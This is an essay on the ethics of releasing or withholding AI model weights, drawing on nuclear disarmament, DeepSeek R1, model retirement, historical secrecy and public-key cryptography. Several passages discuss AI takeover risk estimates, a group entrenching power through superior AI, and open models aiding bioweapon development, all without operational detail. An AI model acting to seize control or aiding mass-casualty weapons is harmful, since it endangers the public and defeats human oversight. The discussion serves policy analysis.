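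Some of the loss can happen quickly. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons for three years from 1958, and several senior staff left the laboratories towards the end. People who worked there at the time recalled that their colleagues came to trust the computer programs too readily. A test after the moratorium showed that staff had badly underestimated how ageing affected some weapons.

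Know-how can also become explicit. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, describes how Iranian engineers lost a significant number of centrifuges before they discovered that the technicians assembling them needed to wear gloves, a detail missing from their ample documentation. After the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation explained the problem on television, anyone could learn this without losing centrifuges.

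Manufacturers build other skills into equipment. Dennis's example is the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, which at first worked in a laboratory only if a technician there had "golden hands". Laboratories can now buy a machine for it. Equipment doesn't remove the need for skill altogether. In the 1980s Iraq bought much of the machinery it wanted for a nuclear weapon, but by 1991 it was still short of people who could make full use of it. Even so, a technique that many people use tends to need less unwritten knowledge each decade, so the best time to forget it is early.

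### Taking a technology apart

*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, by the political scientist Ritchie (2023), considers what would make disarmament hard to reverse. Ritchie points out that a nuclear weapons programme lasts only if a government keeps funding it, modernising its factories, training recruits and persuading politicians that it is worthwhile. To undo it, people must take apart the materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs about what the weapons are for. If they remove only one, the others make it easier to restore. A state that dismantles its warheads but keeps the components and staff could rearm fairly soon, but rearming would be much harder for one that has closed the factories and come to see the weapons as illegitimate.

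Ritchie does not think any process can guarantee irreversibility. A disarmed state that made rearmament a national priority, whatever the time and cost, could probably succeed. He calls his analysis speculative because no established nuclear power has disarmed, although South Africa comes close.

His account requires a change to the first premise of the argument for special caution, that nobody can end the use of something that has diffused. No single actor can end the use of a widely known technique. But a technique stays in use only because people keep choosing to maintain it, so later generations could stop using it and make it slow to revive. The publisher has therefore left them a choice, but one that requires them to agree to stop and then keep to the agreement, which is much harder than declining to publish would have been.

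### What is written down in AI

Much of what developers need to know to build a leading AI model is written down. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, in a 2017 paper, and anyone can download working versions of it in standard software. Many developers also publish accounts of how they trained their models.

AI developers tend to keep back the exact mixture of training data and the code for their largest runs. This knowledge is secret, but most of it isn't tacit. Someone could copy it in minutes, and after a leak it would be as hard to forget as anything the developer had published. So if a published paper leaves out something needed to build a working model, that doesn't prove the missing knowledge would be lost when the people who hold it die.

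The tacit part is easier to see in large training runs, which occupy many machines for weeks and often go wrong. When Meta released its large language model OPT-175B in 2022, it also published the engineers' logbook. *OPT* (Zhang et al., 2022) reports that hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts in two months. The engineers also had to decide what to change when training became unstable, often by trial and error. Their logbook makes some of that experience available to others, as the Iranian broadcast did for the gloves, but a reader still has to recognise the same trouble in a different system.

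AI engineers can acquire such judgment faster than weapon designers can, because a small training experiment may take only hours and they can repeat it at will. The largest runs are more like nuclear tests, because they cost too much to repeat for practice. If every company stopped doing them for twenty years, the skill of managing them would probably fade, but the published methods and the skill of training small models would remain.

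### Reproducing DeepSeek's recipe

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, and a paper describing how the company trained it. In the central step, the model attempts mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. DeepSeek released the model's weights but not the training data or the full training code.

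Within days, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the basic effect in a small model that learned to solve a number puzzle, for about $30 in computing. By the end of the month, Hugging Face had started a public project to reconstruct the missing data and code.

Matching DeepSeek's performance took longer. Yu and colleagues (2025), researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, complained in *DAPO* that developers were concealing key details of such training. When the researchers first applied DeepSeek's basic method to an open-weight model, it scored 30 points on a mathematics competition, whereas DeepSeek had reported 47 with the same starting model. After several changes to the method, they reached 50. They published the changes, code and data in March, about eight weeks after DeepSeek's paper.

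The idea spread in days, and the unpublished details delayed a well-equipped team by about two months. These researchers did not rebuild R1, which was many times larger than the model they used, and a team with fewer machines might have needed much longer. Still, anyone who hoped that unwritten know-how would stop a published AI technique from spreading would have only weeks to act. Yu and colleagues then wrote down much of that know-how.

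Forgetting the technique after that would require what Ritchie describes, which would be difficult for AI. He notes that a state with a large civil nuclear industry can rearm more easily than one without. Civil AI and the worrying applications largely share the same chips, software and university courses, so people could not dismantle these without giving up much that they want for ordinary reasons. A technique is more likely to be forgotten if few people use it, it needs special equipment and it makes nobody any money.

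### Models as a store of know-how

In the 1990s MacKenzie and Spinardi described tacit knowledge as a major barrier to putting human knowledge into AI systems. At the time, programmers often tried to give a machine an expert's skill by writing down the expert's rules. Today's models learn from examples and can pick up skills that nobody has managed to state as rules, such as telling which of two sentences sounds more natural.

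The argument that a technology can be uninvented assumes that people can't copy what they can't put into words. A skill in a model's weights may be as hard to put into words as riding a bicycle, but anyone can copy it by copying the file. Developers can also transfer such skills from one model to another. DeepSeek used R1 to prepare about 800,000 training examples, most of them worked solutions, and trained smaller models on them. The smaller models became much better at reasoning without going through R1's own training.

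A released model can therefore preserve a capability after its creators have retired. Its users don't need to know how to train it, just as a laboratory that buys a DNA-copying machine doesn't need an exceptionally skilled technician. The know-how for making a new model could still be lost while the old one still works.

It is less clear that models preserve manual skills. A model can explain a laboratory procedure and suggest why it failed, but models learn mostly from what people have written or recorded, so they may lack know-how that nobody thought to mention. Developers can let a model practise programming millions of times because a computer can check the results, but they cannot so easily let it practise handling cells.

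Hong and colleagues (February 2026) tested this kind of help in a randomized laboratory trial with 153 novices. Some had help from mid-2025 AI models, and the others had only the internet. About four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks. The models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but with so few finishers, the trial can't rule out that AI doubled or halved the chance of success.

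The result limits the claim that models already store practical know-how in a form that anyone can use. The trial did not test newer models, which may be better at guiding a beginner through a failed step. It also studied only novices, so it provides little evidence about whether a lost technique could be revived after a long gap. The people attempting that would probably be trained scientists who lacked a few particular skills.

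## Open knowledge as an inheritance

If nobody can take away a released model or a published technique, later people can count on having it. They would regret this if it were a weapon and welcome it if it were a cure. One premise of the argument for special caution is that diffusion removes options later people would otherwise have had. An advocate of openness can reply that diffusion gives them many more options than it removes.

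### Knowledge does not run out

Economists call a good non-rival if one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. Oil is rival because nobody in 2126 can use a barrel that someone burned in 2026, so each generation has to choose between using oil and leaving it for later ones. A species can renew itself, but only if people leave enough of it alive. By contrast, people have used Pythagoras' theorem for more than two thousand years without using any of it up. A generation can use everything it knows and still pass all of it on, although somebody has to look after the copies and practise the skills, as MacKenzie and Spinardi's work on nuclear weapons showed.

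A patent or a password can keep people from using non-rival knowledge, even though their use would leave no less of it for anyone else. Advocates of openness object to this waste.

Model weights are non-rival too, since copying a file leaves the original intact. Running a model is rival, however, because each answer uses chips and electricity that nobody else can use at that moment. Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025), in *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, expect this scarcity to push companies towards restricting access. They imagine 1.47 billion smartphones each sending 60 requests a second to AI models at peak times, or about 88 billion requests a second in total. The rate per phone looks much too high, but their concern would still apply at a lower rate.

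### Knowledge in theories of what we hand down

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls counted knowledge, culture, techniques and skills, along with factories and machines, as capital that one generation saves for the next. To find the right rate of saving, he imagined people choosing a rule without knowing which generation they belong to. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they must choose a rule that they would want all earlier generations to have followed, so they would reject any rule that let earlier generations destroy knowledge.

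Rawls's principle demands less than an advocate of openness might hope. While a society is still building just institutions, people must save what their successors will need to complete them. Once those institutions are secure, justice requires no further saving, although Rawls adds that each generation should leave at least the equivalent of what it received. A society with secure institutions could probably withhold one new model and still meet both requirements. If a technique made just institutions harder to maintain, handing it on would defeat the purpose of saving. A generation could also save its knowledge without publishing it, by keeping it in a closed archive that its successors could open.

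UNESCO's *Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations* (1997) gives advocates of openness some support, but less than its title suggests. Article 7 makes present generations responsible for protecting and transmitting "tangible and intangible cultural heritage". Scientific knowledge might count as intangible heritage, but no article names it. The declaration mentions scientific and technological progress in Articles 4 and 6, which require that it not harm life on Earth or endanger the human species. Article 8 allows people to use the common heritage of humankind if they do not compromise it irreversibly. Knowledge easily meets that condition, but some applications of it may not.

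Crowcroft and colleagues apply the idea of inheritance to AI. Developers train their models on texts, images and research that the public produced over centuries. They see the expiry of patents and copyrights, and public libraries that lend to rich and poor alike, as signs that knowledge ultimately belongs to everyone. They conclude that a company privatises the benefits of public knowledge when it restricts what its models produce.

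The comparison with patents is good because an inventor gets a patent by publishing the invention and loses it after a fixed term. No similar rule forces a company to publish secret model weights after twenty years. The argument from public knowledge is weaker because knowledge is non-rival. When a company trains a model on a library's books, everyone else can still read them, so the company withholds only what it has added. The public may still have a fair claim to share in the benefits, but cheap hosted access could satisfy that claim without anyone releasing weights.

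### What people can do with the weights

The best case for releasing the weights themselves comes from science. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) examines what researchers can reliably conclude from a model when they can see only its input and output text.

Hosted models are difficult to study because they change. The paper cites a test of whether models could recognise prime numbers, in which scores varied by up to 60 percent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both GPT-3.5 versions have since gone offline, so nobody can repeat the test on them. Michaelov and colleagues say that research on a retired model "expires" with it. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run the same version again in ten years.

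It is also hard to tell which part of a hosted product produced a given result. If a chatbot gets a sum right, the language model may have worked it out, or the company may have attached a calculator. Hidden instructions and filters can also affect the output. A researcher who has the weights can run the model without these additions.

The text a model produces shows only part of what it computed. Take a story in which Marissa forgets her pillow on a camping trip and stuffs an old sweater with something instead. A researcher may want to know whether the model rates "leaves" as more probable than "water", even if it rates "clothes" highest. Anyone with the weights can read off both probabilities and study the internal calculations that led to them, neither of which a chat window shows.

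Losing access to a closed model matters less for some kinds of work. If a mathematician uses one to find a proof, other people can check the proof after the model is gone. A single success also shows that some system can do the task. Open weights are not always enough, either. Researchers may need the training data to find out whether a model had already seen the test questions, and differences in hardware can alter its answers. People in 2060 who want to know how chatbots affected their grandparents would need the whole product, including the filters and hidden instructions. Michaelov and colleagues themselves recommend studying deployed systems for questions about society, but those are the systems that later historians are least likely to be able to run.

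*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) advises sociologists to start with small, open models, because replicating a finding requires reliably repeating the task behind it. The paper describes a re-examination of seven papers that each claimed a training method had improved a model's reasoning. The claimed improvements disappeared because the seven papers had scored the original models too low. That kind of check requires access to the original model.

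Open weights also let people change a model for purposes that its developer would never pay for. For example, a university working with a language that has 50,000 speakers could continue training an open-weight model on local newspapers and recordings, keep private material on its own machines, and share the result with anyone who wants to improve it. Some companies let customers adapt hosted models, but the customers don't own the result. OpenAI closed its self-service adaptation programme to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers won't be able to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Their adapted models will stop working when OpenAI retires the base models.

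### What happens to retired models

Hosted models are available for only a short time. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and plans to shut it down for developers on 11 December 2026, sixteen months later. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that GPT-4o was removed from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, and developers will lose access to it on 14 January 2027. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for most generally available models but may give as little as two weeks for previews. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated machines to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

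Whisper, OpenAI's speech transcription model, illustrates the difference that open weights make. OpenAI will withdraw the hosted version, whisper-1, on 26 February 2027. But it published Whisper's weights in 2022, so an archive that transcribes its recordings with a downloaded copy can keep doing so.

A company can retire a model without deleting it. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of every model it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic explained that the cost of keeping models available to the public rises roughly in proportion to their number, whereas storing them is cheap. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomed this as more than he had seen from any other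 AI laboratory, but wanted some practical way for people to use the old models.

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its website, and to developers on request. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that later models may not get the same treatment.

So the commitment guarantees that a copy of the weights will exist, but very little about who may use it. Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have also mentions an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete the weights. Anthropic promises only to "try to find a way" to preserve them if the company ceases to exist. Outsiders also can't check the archive.

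Open weights don't depend on one company's survival, but they can still disappear through neglect, so Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to store their own copies. A public archive with a duty to preserve models and a date for opening them would probably serve distant generations better than either arrangement. It would also leave those generations free to keep a dangerous model closed, but it wouldn't help a researcher who wants to repeat an experiment next year.

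### What each person can do and what everyone can choose

The case for diffusion so far has been about individual options, the things one person can do without others' cooperation. People also have collective options, arrangements that exist only if nearly everyone goes along with them. For example, a train passenger can choose to keep quiet, but a quiet carriage requires nearly all the passengers to do so.

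Releasing a model lets each person do more, but it also takes away the collective option of living in a world where nobody has the capability. Later generations could restore that option only if everyone who had the capability gave it up.

In Article 2 of its declaration, UNESCO calls for future generations to enjoy "full freedom of choice" over their political, economic and social systems, which people can only choose collectively. The declaration can therefore support both handing on knowledge and leaving people able to decide together what to do with it.

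Withholding a model's weights preserves the option of eliminating the capability. The developer still has the model, but it or a government could delete the weights. That option no longer exists if an equally good substitute is already on thousands of hard drives.

Once a model that transcribes and translates a language with 50,000 speakers is released, a family can read a great-grandmother's letters, a clinic can talk to elderly patients, and a programmer can build a better version. The speakers can no longer choose a world without machine translation of their language. Some might have wanted that, perhaps because they fear eavesdropping or dislike outsiders profiting from their recordings. But a family that dislikes the model can mostly ignore it, and the town council can keep its human interpreters. For most people the lost option was worth little, so it is fair to say the release gave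 them more options.

Suppose a downloadable model could reliably guide a trained biologist through making a virus more contagious. Vaccine researchers might gain something from it, though experts dispute how much such access helps defenders. Someone who wants to cause an epidemic would gain a great deal. Everyone else would no longer live in a world where few people can do this, and refusing to download the model wouldn't change that.

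Governments could respond to the release with defences such as screening DNA orders. These defences were optional before, but governments can no longer safely decide against them. Later governments inherit the expense, along with whatever intrusion into laboratories the screening involves.

### Whether "more options" is the right description

Non-rivalry explains why the two cases differ, because it concerns having knowledge and implies nothing about the effects of using it. When a second person learns to pick a lock, the first knows no less, but the lock protects the house less well.

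Many models fall between the translator and the virus guide. One example would be a model that can name any stranger from a photograph. Each user gains that ability, but everyone, including people who have never heard of the model, loses the ability to walk through a city unrecognised. If people valued that anonymity more than they value naming strangers, each of them could gain the new ability and still be worse off.

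An option can also remain available but become harder to choose. Once a model that writes good job applications is in common use, an applicant can still write her own, but she competes with people who use the model. Crowcroft and colleagues fear that people who have spent years acquiring a skill will lose their advantage to those who can pay for AI, and they argue for wider access on that basis. Wider access would make the competition fairer, but it wouldn't restore the option of competing without AI against others who also don't use it.

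To judge how a release affects later choices, it is more useful to ask what people can still do if they want no part in the new capability than to count the options it adds. The count depends on how finely the options are described, and it would wrongly show a net gain from a release that enabled a thousand harmless uses and one epidemic. People who avoid the translation model can carry on much as before. With the face-recognition model, they can carry on only under burdens that other people impose on them, and the virus guide may leave them no way to avoid the danger.

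An advocate of openness can object that this argument would count against every invention, since each one removes the option of a world without it. Printing removed the option of a Europe without printed books, and hardly anyone thinks Gutenberg wronged his successors. The advocate is right that losing a collective option is not in itself a reason for caution. It becomes one only if later people might have good reason to want the world that the release rules out, and they seem unlikely to want a world without a translation model.

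This weakens the argument for special caution, which was meant to hold even for someone quite unsure whether a release would do harm. To accept it, that person needs at least some reason to think that later people might want to be rid of the capability. But developers may not know at release which kind of model they have, since other people will adapt it and find uses that nobody tested.

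## What withholding can lose for good

The argument for special caution treats withholding as the reversible choice. In the simplest case this is hard to deny, because a company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can still publish them later, but cannot make them private again once it has. Advocates of openness accept this too. Brooks, who wants the most capable models to be open by default, concedes in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) that it may be impossible to withdraw an open model if people discover a dangerous ability only after release.

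Later release is possible only if the holder still has the weights or the know-how and whoever is in charge by then wants to publish. A company that has deleted a retired model no longer meets the first condition. Even when both are met, publishing does not undo what happened while the capability was withheld.

### People who could not wait

The Chamberlens, a family of French refugees who settled in England in 1569, were the only people who had obstetric forceps, which grip a baby's head and help draw it out in difficult births. Science Museum Group's *Chamberlen-type obstetrical forceps* tentatively credits the invention to Peter Chamberlen the Elder, who died in 1631, and records that the family kept it secret for over 100 years. According to Case Western Reserve University, they reportedly blindfolded their patients, sent everyone else out of the room and used noisemakers to confuse anyone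 listening at the door.

Hugh Chamberlen tried to sell the secret in Paris in 1670. According to Phillips's *Men-Midwives of the past*, Chamberlen demonstrated it on a patient of the leading French obstetrician, François Mauriceau, and killed her by rupturing her uterus. Two years later he published an English translation of Mauriceau's textbook. In the preface he criticised the common practice of pulling a child out with hooks fastened in its head, but did not reveal his alternative.

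The family could have published the design at any time, and it was common knowledge by the 1730s, but that was too late for the women and children who had already died. History Today (2025) refers to many lives lost during the century of secrecy, though nobody can say how many. Earlier publication would have saved fewer lives than a simple count of difficult births suggests, because doctors were slow to take up forceps even once they knew of them, and because the instrument was itself dangerous, as the death in Paris shows.

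The same reasoning applies to any withheld tool that would save lives. If a model could help doctors prevent 10,000 deaths a year, keeping it from everyone for five years would lead to 50,000 preventable deaths, and publishing it in the sixth year would not reverse them. A hosted model avoids most of this loss because doctors can use it without having the weights. They lose only the uses that require the weights, such as running the model in a clinic with no internet connection.

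The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives much more weight to the harm of delay. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Counting only people who already exist, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, calls this kind of accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances.

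Their dispute is about when to build a system, not whether to publish its weights. But Bostrom's restriction to existing people matters here, because lost time mostly harms the living. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, point out that someone else would probably have invented the light bulb soon after Edison, so it is unclear whether he made any lasting difference. Most delays to a useful drug probably have no clear lasting effect either, unless the drug would have stopped a pandemic in the meantime. So when a developer withholds a useful model for the sake of later generations, the people who lose out are mainly those alive now.

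### A lead that becomes permanent

Later generations could lose much more if somebody uses the delay to gain power and keep it. Clarke and Whittlestone describe a feedback loop in which companies with more data, computing power and skilled staff build better products, win more customers and so gain more of all three. A group with far better AI than anyone else might take control suddenly, or gradually if machines did most work and their owners came to control the economy. The group could then use AI to find and suppress its opponents, or build its aims into systems that would pursue them reliably for a very long time.

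Publishing the model at that stage might achieve little, since the group would also have the data centres, the money and perhaps the police. The group would also decide whether to publish, so the people able to reverse the withholding would be those with the least reason to do so.

Brooks worried about a more immediate problem, an emerging consensus among companies to open their second-best models and charge for access to the best. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of GPT-OSS, a model less capable than the hosted GPT-5 it released two days later. Meta had delayed its largest open model and suggested that it might keep future ones closed. Brooks predicted that the result would be "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies would have to automate everything they do but "rent their digital plows from a handful of companies". They could not inspect the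 models or adapt them freely, and would have to take the provider's word that their data was private. The customers who lost Fable 5 overnight in June 2026 depended on a provider in this way.

Such dependence ends if a comparable open model appears, and Moonshot and others have published strong ones since Brooks wrote. It would be much harder to escape if the leaders could use their advantage to extend it, as Clarke and Whittlestone fear. Openness wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Brooks admits that if progress depends on ever larger training runs, only a few rich companies will be able to build the best models, and they may share them only for a time.

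Critics of openness can reply that it also spreads the means of seizing power. A government that wants to watch its citizens can download a model as easily as a dissident can, and has more chips to run it on. Brooks acknowledges that the developer of a closed model can suspend users such as China's People's Liberation Army. Developers cannot do this once they have published a model's weights. Publishing weights also gives no one extra computing power, so the holders of the largest data centres may gain the most from it.

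Release therefore protects best against a dominant company when several rivals have the machines to use what is released. It would do less against a state that already controls most of the computing power in its territory. Governments can also restrain a dominant company in ways they could later change, such as making it sell access to competitors on equal terms.

Brooks would permit powerful open models unless good evidence showed an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures could not reduce. In August 2025 Brooks wrote that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That claim is harder to defend now that Anthropic says Mythos 5 has offensive abilities that no other model matches. But the worry about dependence also grows as models improve, so the progress that makes release more dangerous also makes withholding more likely to entrench somebody's power.

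### Greenblatt's weighing of deaths against control

People can keep the ability to do something and still miss the moment when it would have done the most good. Clarke and Whittlestone cite Japan, which largely eliminated firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns and kept its samurai-dominated order for over 200 years. Japan took up firearms again after 1853, but under threat of Western colonisation, and it had to adopt Western customs and institutions its rulers had not wanted.

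Some benefits of openness depend on timing too. A method published while engineers are still settling on a standard can shape that standard, but a few years later they would have to replace equipment to adopt it. Safety researchers also have limited time, because they need to learn how to control very powerful AI before anyone builds it.

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (mid-2025), the AI safety researcher Greenblatt tried to weigh this benefit for research against the deaths that release might cause. Anthropic had just announced that it could not rule out Claude Opus 4 significantly helping people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction, especially biological ones. Greenblatt considered what would happen if developers published the weights of models that could give such help.

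Greenblatt estimated that open models would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, compared with a world where such models stay closed and have good safeguards. This is an average over many possible years. Nobody would die in most of them, but millions would die in a few. He put the deaths from COVID at around 30 million and thought that open models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". Multiplying 30 million by 0.1% gives only 30,000 deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the added chance would have to be about 0.33%, or some of the pandemics would have to be deadlier than COVID. Greenblatt does stress that a few extreme events account for much of the risk, and that one attack might inspire others.

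At $1 million to $10 million per life, the damage comes to $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubted that open weights would add that much to the economy beyond what closed models already offered. On economic grounds alone, he would have counted release as harmful.

Greenblatt nevertheless concluded that release would probably do more good than harm, because he was more worried about AI takeover. He thought the chance of a takeover was roughly 30 percent, and he expected perhaps 20 percent of humanity to die from AI takeover and other causes. Open weights let safety researchers outside the companies retrain models as they like and study their internal workings. They also make the public more aware of what AI can do, which Greenblatt thought would also reduce the risk of a human coup using AI.

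With 8 billion people alive, 20 percent is 1.6 billion expected deaths. A year of open release would have to reduce that toll by one part in 16,000 to offset 100,000 deaths. Greenblatt's conclusion therefore hardly depends on his estimate of deaths from bioweapons, since even if the true figure were ten times higher, a reduction of one part in 1,600 would be enough. But it depends heavily on whether open weights reduce the larger risk at all. If they increased it by one part in 16,000, for example by helping more people to build powerful systems quickly, release would add another 100,000 expected deaths to those from bioweapons. Greenblatt recognised this possibility and did not claim to have fully justified his view that the net effect was good.

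Readers of the essay raised doubts about this. One had found little sign that safety researchers used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models rather than much smaller ones. If researchers mostly use small models, developers could publish those and keep the large ones closed with little loss to research. Another reader pointed out that a state like North Korea, which probably could not build a leading model, might be able to adapt one that someone else had published.

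Greenblatt conceded that the benefits of open weights would be substantially lower if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. This matters because a company can grant such access and later end it. The lost chance comes from shutting researchers out, and companies can avoid that without giving everyone the weights.

He called release "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit and would not campaign for it, though he thought people worried about AI takeover should not campaign against it either. He wanted developers to filter virology out of the training data, which he guessed might cut the risk by half or two thirds. He also wanted companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers properly. He expected open release to become harmful once models could speed up progress in AI methods by about half, or copy and sustain themselves without human help, so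 his verdict covers only a limited range of ability. It is unclear whether models had entered that range when he wrote, since the trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit to laboratory novices from models of that time.

### How secrets end

The holder of a secret often doesn't choose when it gets out. By the time Hugh Chamberlen sold his family's design for obstetric forceps, it had leaked, and Meta's first LLaMA weights leaked within about a week of their release to researchers. Governments sometimes disclose secrets deliberately, but late. Singh notes in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* that the United States declassified its wartime Navajo code in 1968, and that Britain waited until the 1970s to acknowledge the codebreakers of Bletchley Park. Other people may make the same discovery independently. These examples probably make secrecy look more fragile than it is, because nobody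 can count the secrets that people are still keeping or that died with their holders.

Public-key cryptography is a good case to examine because both its secret and its public discoverers left dated papers. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* describes the ideas behind it as the foundation of most security protocols in regular use on the internet. In the 1960s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first needed a safe way to share a secret key. Banks sent keys by courier in padlocked briefcases. Ellis's *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* calls the quantity of keys "a headache" for the armed forces.

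James Ellis worked for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. He found a clue in a wartime Bell Telephone report, which proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, even though the speakers had never shared a key. In January 1970 Ellis proved that written messages could, in principle, be protected in a similar way.

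His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and sends out the product, which anyone can use to encrypt a message. Decrypting it requires the two primes, and nobody knew a quick way to recover them from the product. Malcolm Williamson later devised a method for agreeing on a key in public. Two people start from the same number *x*. One sends *x* to the power *a*, the other sends *x* to the power *b*, and each raises the number they receive to their own secret power. Both end up with *x* to the power *ab*. At each step they keep only the remainder after dividing by the same large number, which makes it very hard for an eavesdropper to work out *a* or *b*.

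Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford knew nothing of this work, and neither did Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT, whose method became known as RSA. The dates in Ellis's account give these intervals:

| Discovery | GCHQ's secret paper | First public paper | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret is possible | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
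| A method using the product of two primes | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Agreeing on a key by exchanging powers | August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months |

The last interval understates GCHQ's lead, because Williamson had the idea well before he wrote it down. GCHQ did not acknowledge any of this until December 1997, a month after Ellis died. Singh reports that GCHQ was about to acknowledge it in 1987 but became more cautious after Peter Wright, a retired intelligence officer, published his memoir *Spycatcher*.

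### Who lost by GCHQ's silence

Arms inspectors may have lost the most from British secrecy. The public work led to the digital signature, which proves who sent a message. Campbell (1999) reports in *Going to war over prime numbers* that a leading American designer of arms-control verification systems first read about it in *Scientific American* and started work immediately. By 1986, RSA was running inside American monitoring equipment around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wondered in a remark to Campbell whether British secrecy had delayed the end of the Cold War. That is speculation, since the Soviet government also had to agree to the equipment.

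Ordinary users probably lost less, because few people would have used encryption for shopping in 1974. Robert Hannigan, then GCHQ's director, discussed the episode in a speech at MIT, *Front doors and strong locks* (Hannigan, 2016). He explained that the high cost of processing made the technique difficult to use at first, and that it became essential only with the internet.

GCHQ's silence may have cost them more through patents. Stanford and MIT patented the methods in the United States, and the companies that controlled the patents charged for licences. The main Stanford patent expired in 1997, and RSA's ran until September 2000, according to the *New York Times* articles by Peter Wayner in UC Irvine's *History of Public-Key Cryptography* (2000). Williamson told Wayner that mathematical equations were not patentable in Britain at the time, so anyone could have used the invention. If GCHQ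 had published Cocks's paper in 1973, MIT would presumably have found it hard to claim the same method as new. But Hellman also blamed export restrictions and slow standard-setting for the delay in adopting encryption.

The secrecy also hurt GCHQ and its own customers. Williamson wrote in a secret paper that he had "come to doubt the whole theory" and needed help from someone who knew more number theory. Campbell points out that an academic could have asked the best mathematicians in the world, but Williamson could not. Ellis later told Diffie that the Americans had done much more with the idea. Schneier (1998) notes in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the first military device to use it appeared only in the 1980s.

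Schneier thinks GCHQ never understood what it had, because soldiers get their keys through the chain of command and rarely need to talk securely to strangers. He goes too far when he says the British did not see the technique as a solution to key management, since Ellis began with that problem. He seems right about digital signatures, which Ellis's history doesn't mention.

GCHQ had reasons for keeping the method secret. Ellis argued that cryptography is most valuable when potential adversaries know as little as possible about it. If GCHQ had published in 1970, the Soviet Union could have used the method too. GCHQ also intercepts other people's messages, which is harder when everyone has strong encryption. Hannigan admitted that the agency had not been "instinctively keen to share".

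GCHQ kept the secret for almost 28 years, but the public waited at most about six and a half for the main idea. Independent discovery limited the loss because a few academics could solve the problem with little more than pencil and paper. When GCHQ published, it corrected the historical record but added almost nothing to what people could do. A capability that requires billions of dollars of computing power might stay with its first holder for longer, and entrenchment is most likely when that happens.

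### Release and withholding compared

| | Release | Withholding |
|---|---|---|
| What can people undo? | Easy access and much lawful use, but not the surviving copies or harm already done | The secrecy, if the holder still has the weights or know-how, but not deaths, missed chances or an entrenched lead |
| Who can do it? | Hosts and governments in part; nobody completely | The holder alone, or outsiders through a leak or rediscovery |
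| At what cost? | Takedowns are cheap, but policing data centres and building defences are expensive | Uploading a file costs little, but the holder gives up income or an advantage |
| How soon? | Days for a takedown, months or years for wider controls | Hours to publish, perhaps years before most people benefit |

Withholding is easier to reverse than release if we consider only who controls a file. The comparison changes if we ask, as Pols and Romijn do, who is able to reverse the choice. The Chamberlens could have revealed their secret obstetric forceps at any time, but the women who needed the forceps had no way to make them do so. A developer's power to publish later does not help a patient who dies first, and it does little for later generations if the developer's successors have good reasons never to use it.

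The permanent losses from withholding a model's weights depend on how long the withholding lasts and who can use the model in the meantime. Six months of testing, during which doctors and safety researchers can use the model on the developer's servers, would probably cause little permanent loss. Thirty years of exclusive use by one company or government could take as many choices from later generations as publishing the weights would.

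## When it pays to postpone an irreversible choice

Even a short delay has drawbacks, so a developer that holds a model back has to judge whether the benefits of waiting outweigh them. Since the 1970s, economists have studied when to delay irreversible choices, mostly those involving land and pollution. Their central result gives the argument for special caution its most precise available support, but it holds only under conditions that a real release may not meet.

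Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, used the case of an authority deciding whether to fell a redwood forest to show that the usual method of comparison tends to undervalue waiting. Under that method, the authority fells the forest if the average benefit of felling now exceeds the average cost. This ignores the chance to decide later with better information.

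Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year. He showed that people who expect to know more before a later choice should take a less irreversible position today. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, put subjects in this situation and found that their choices strongly supported Henry's result.

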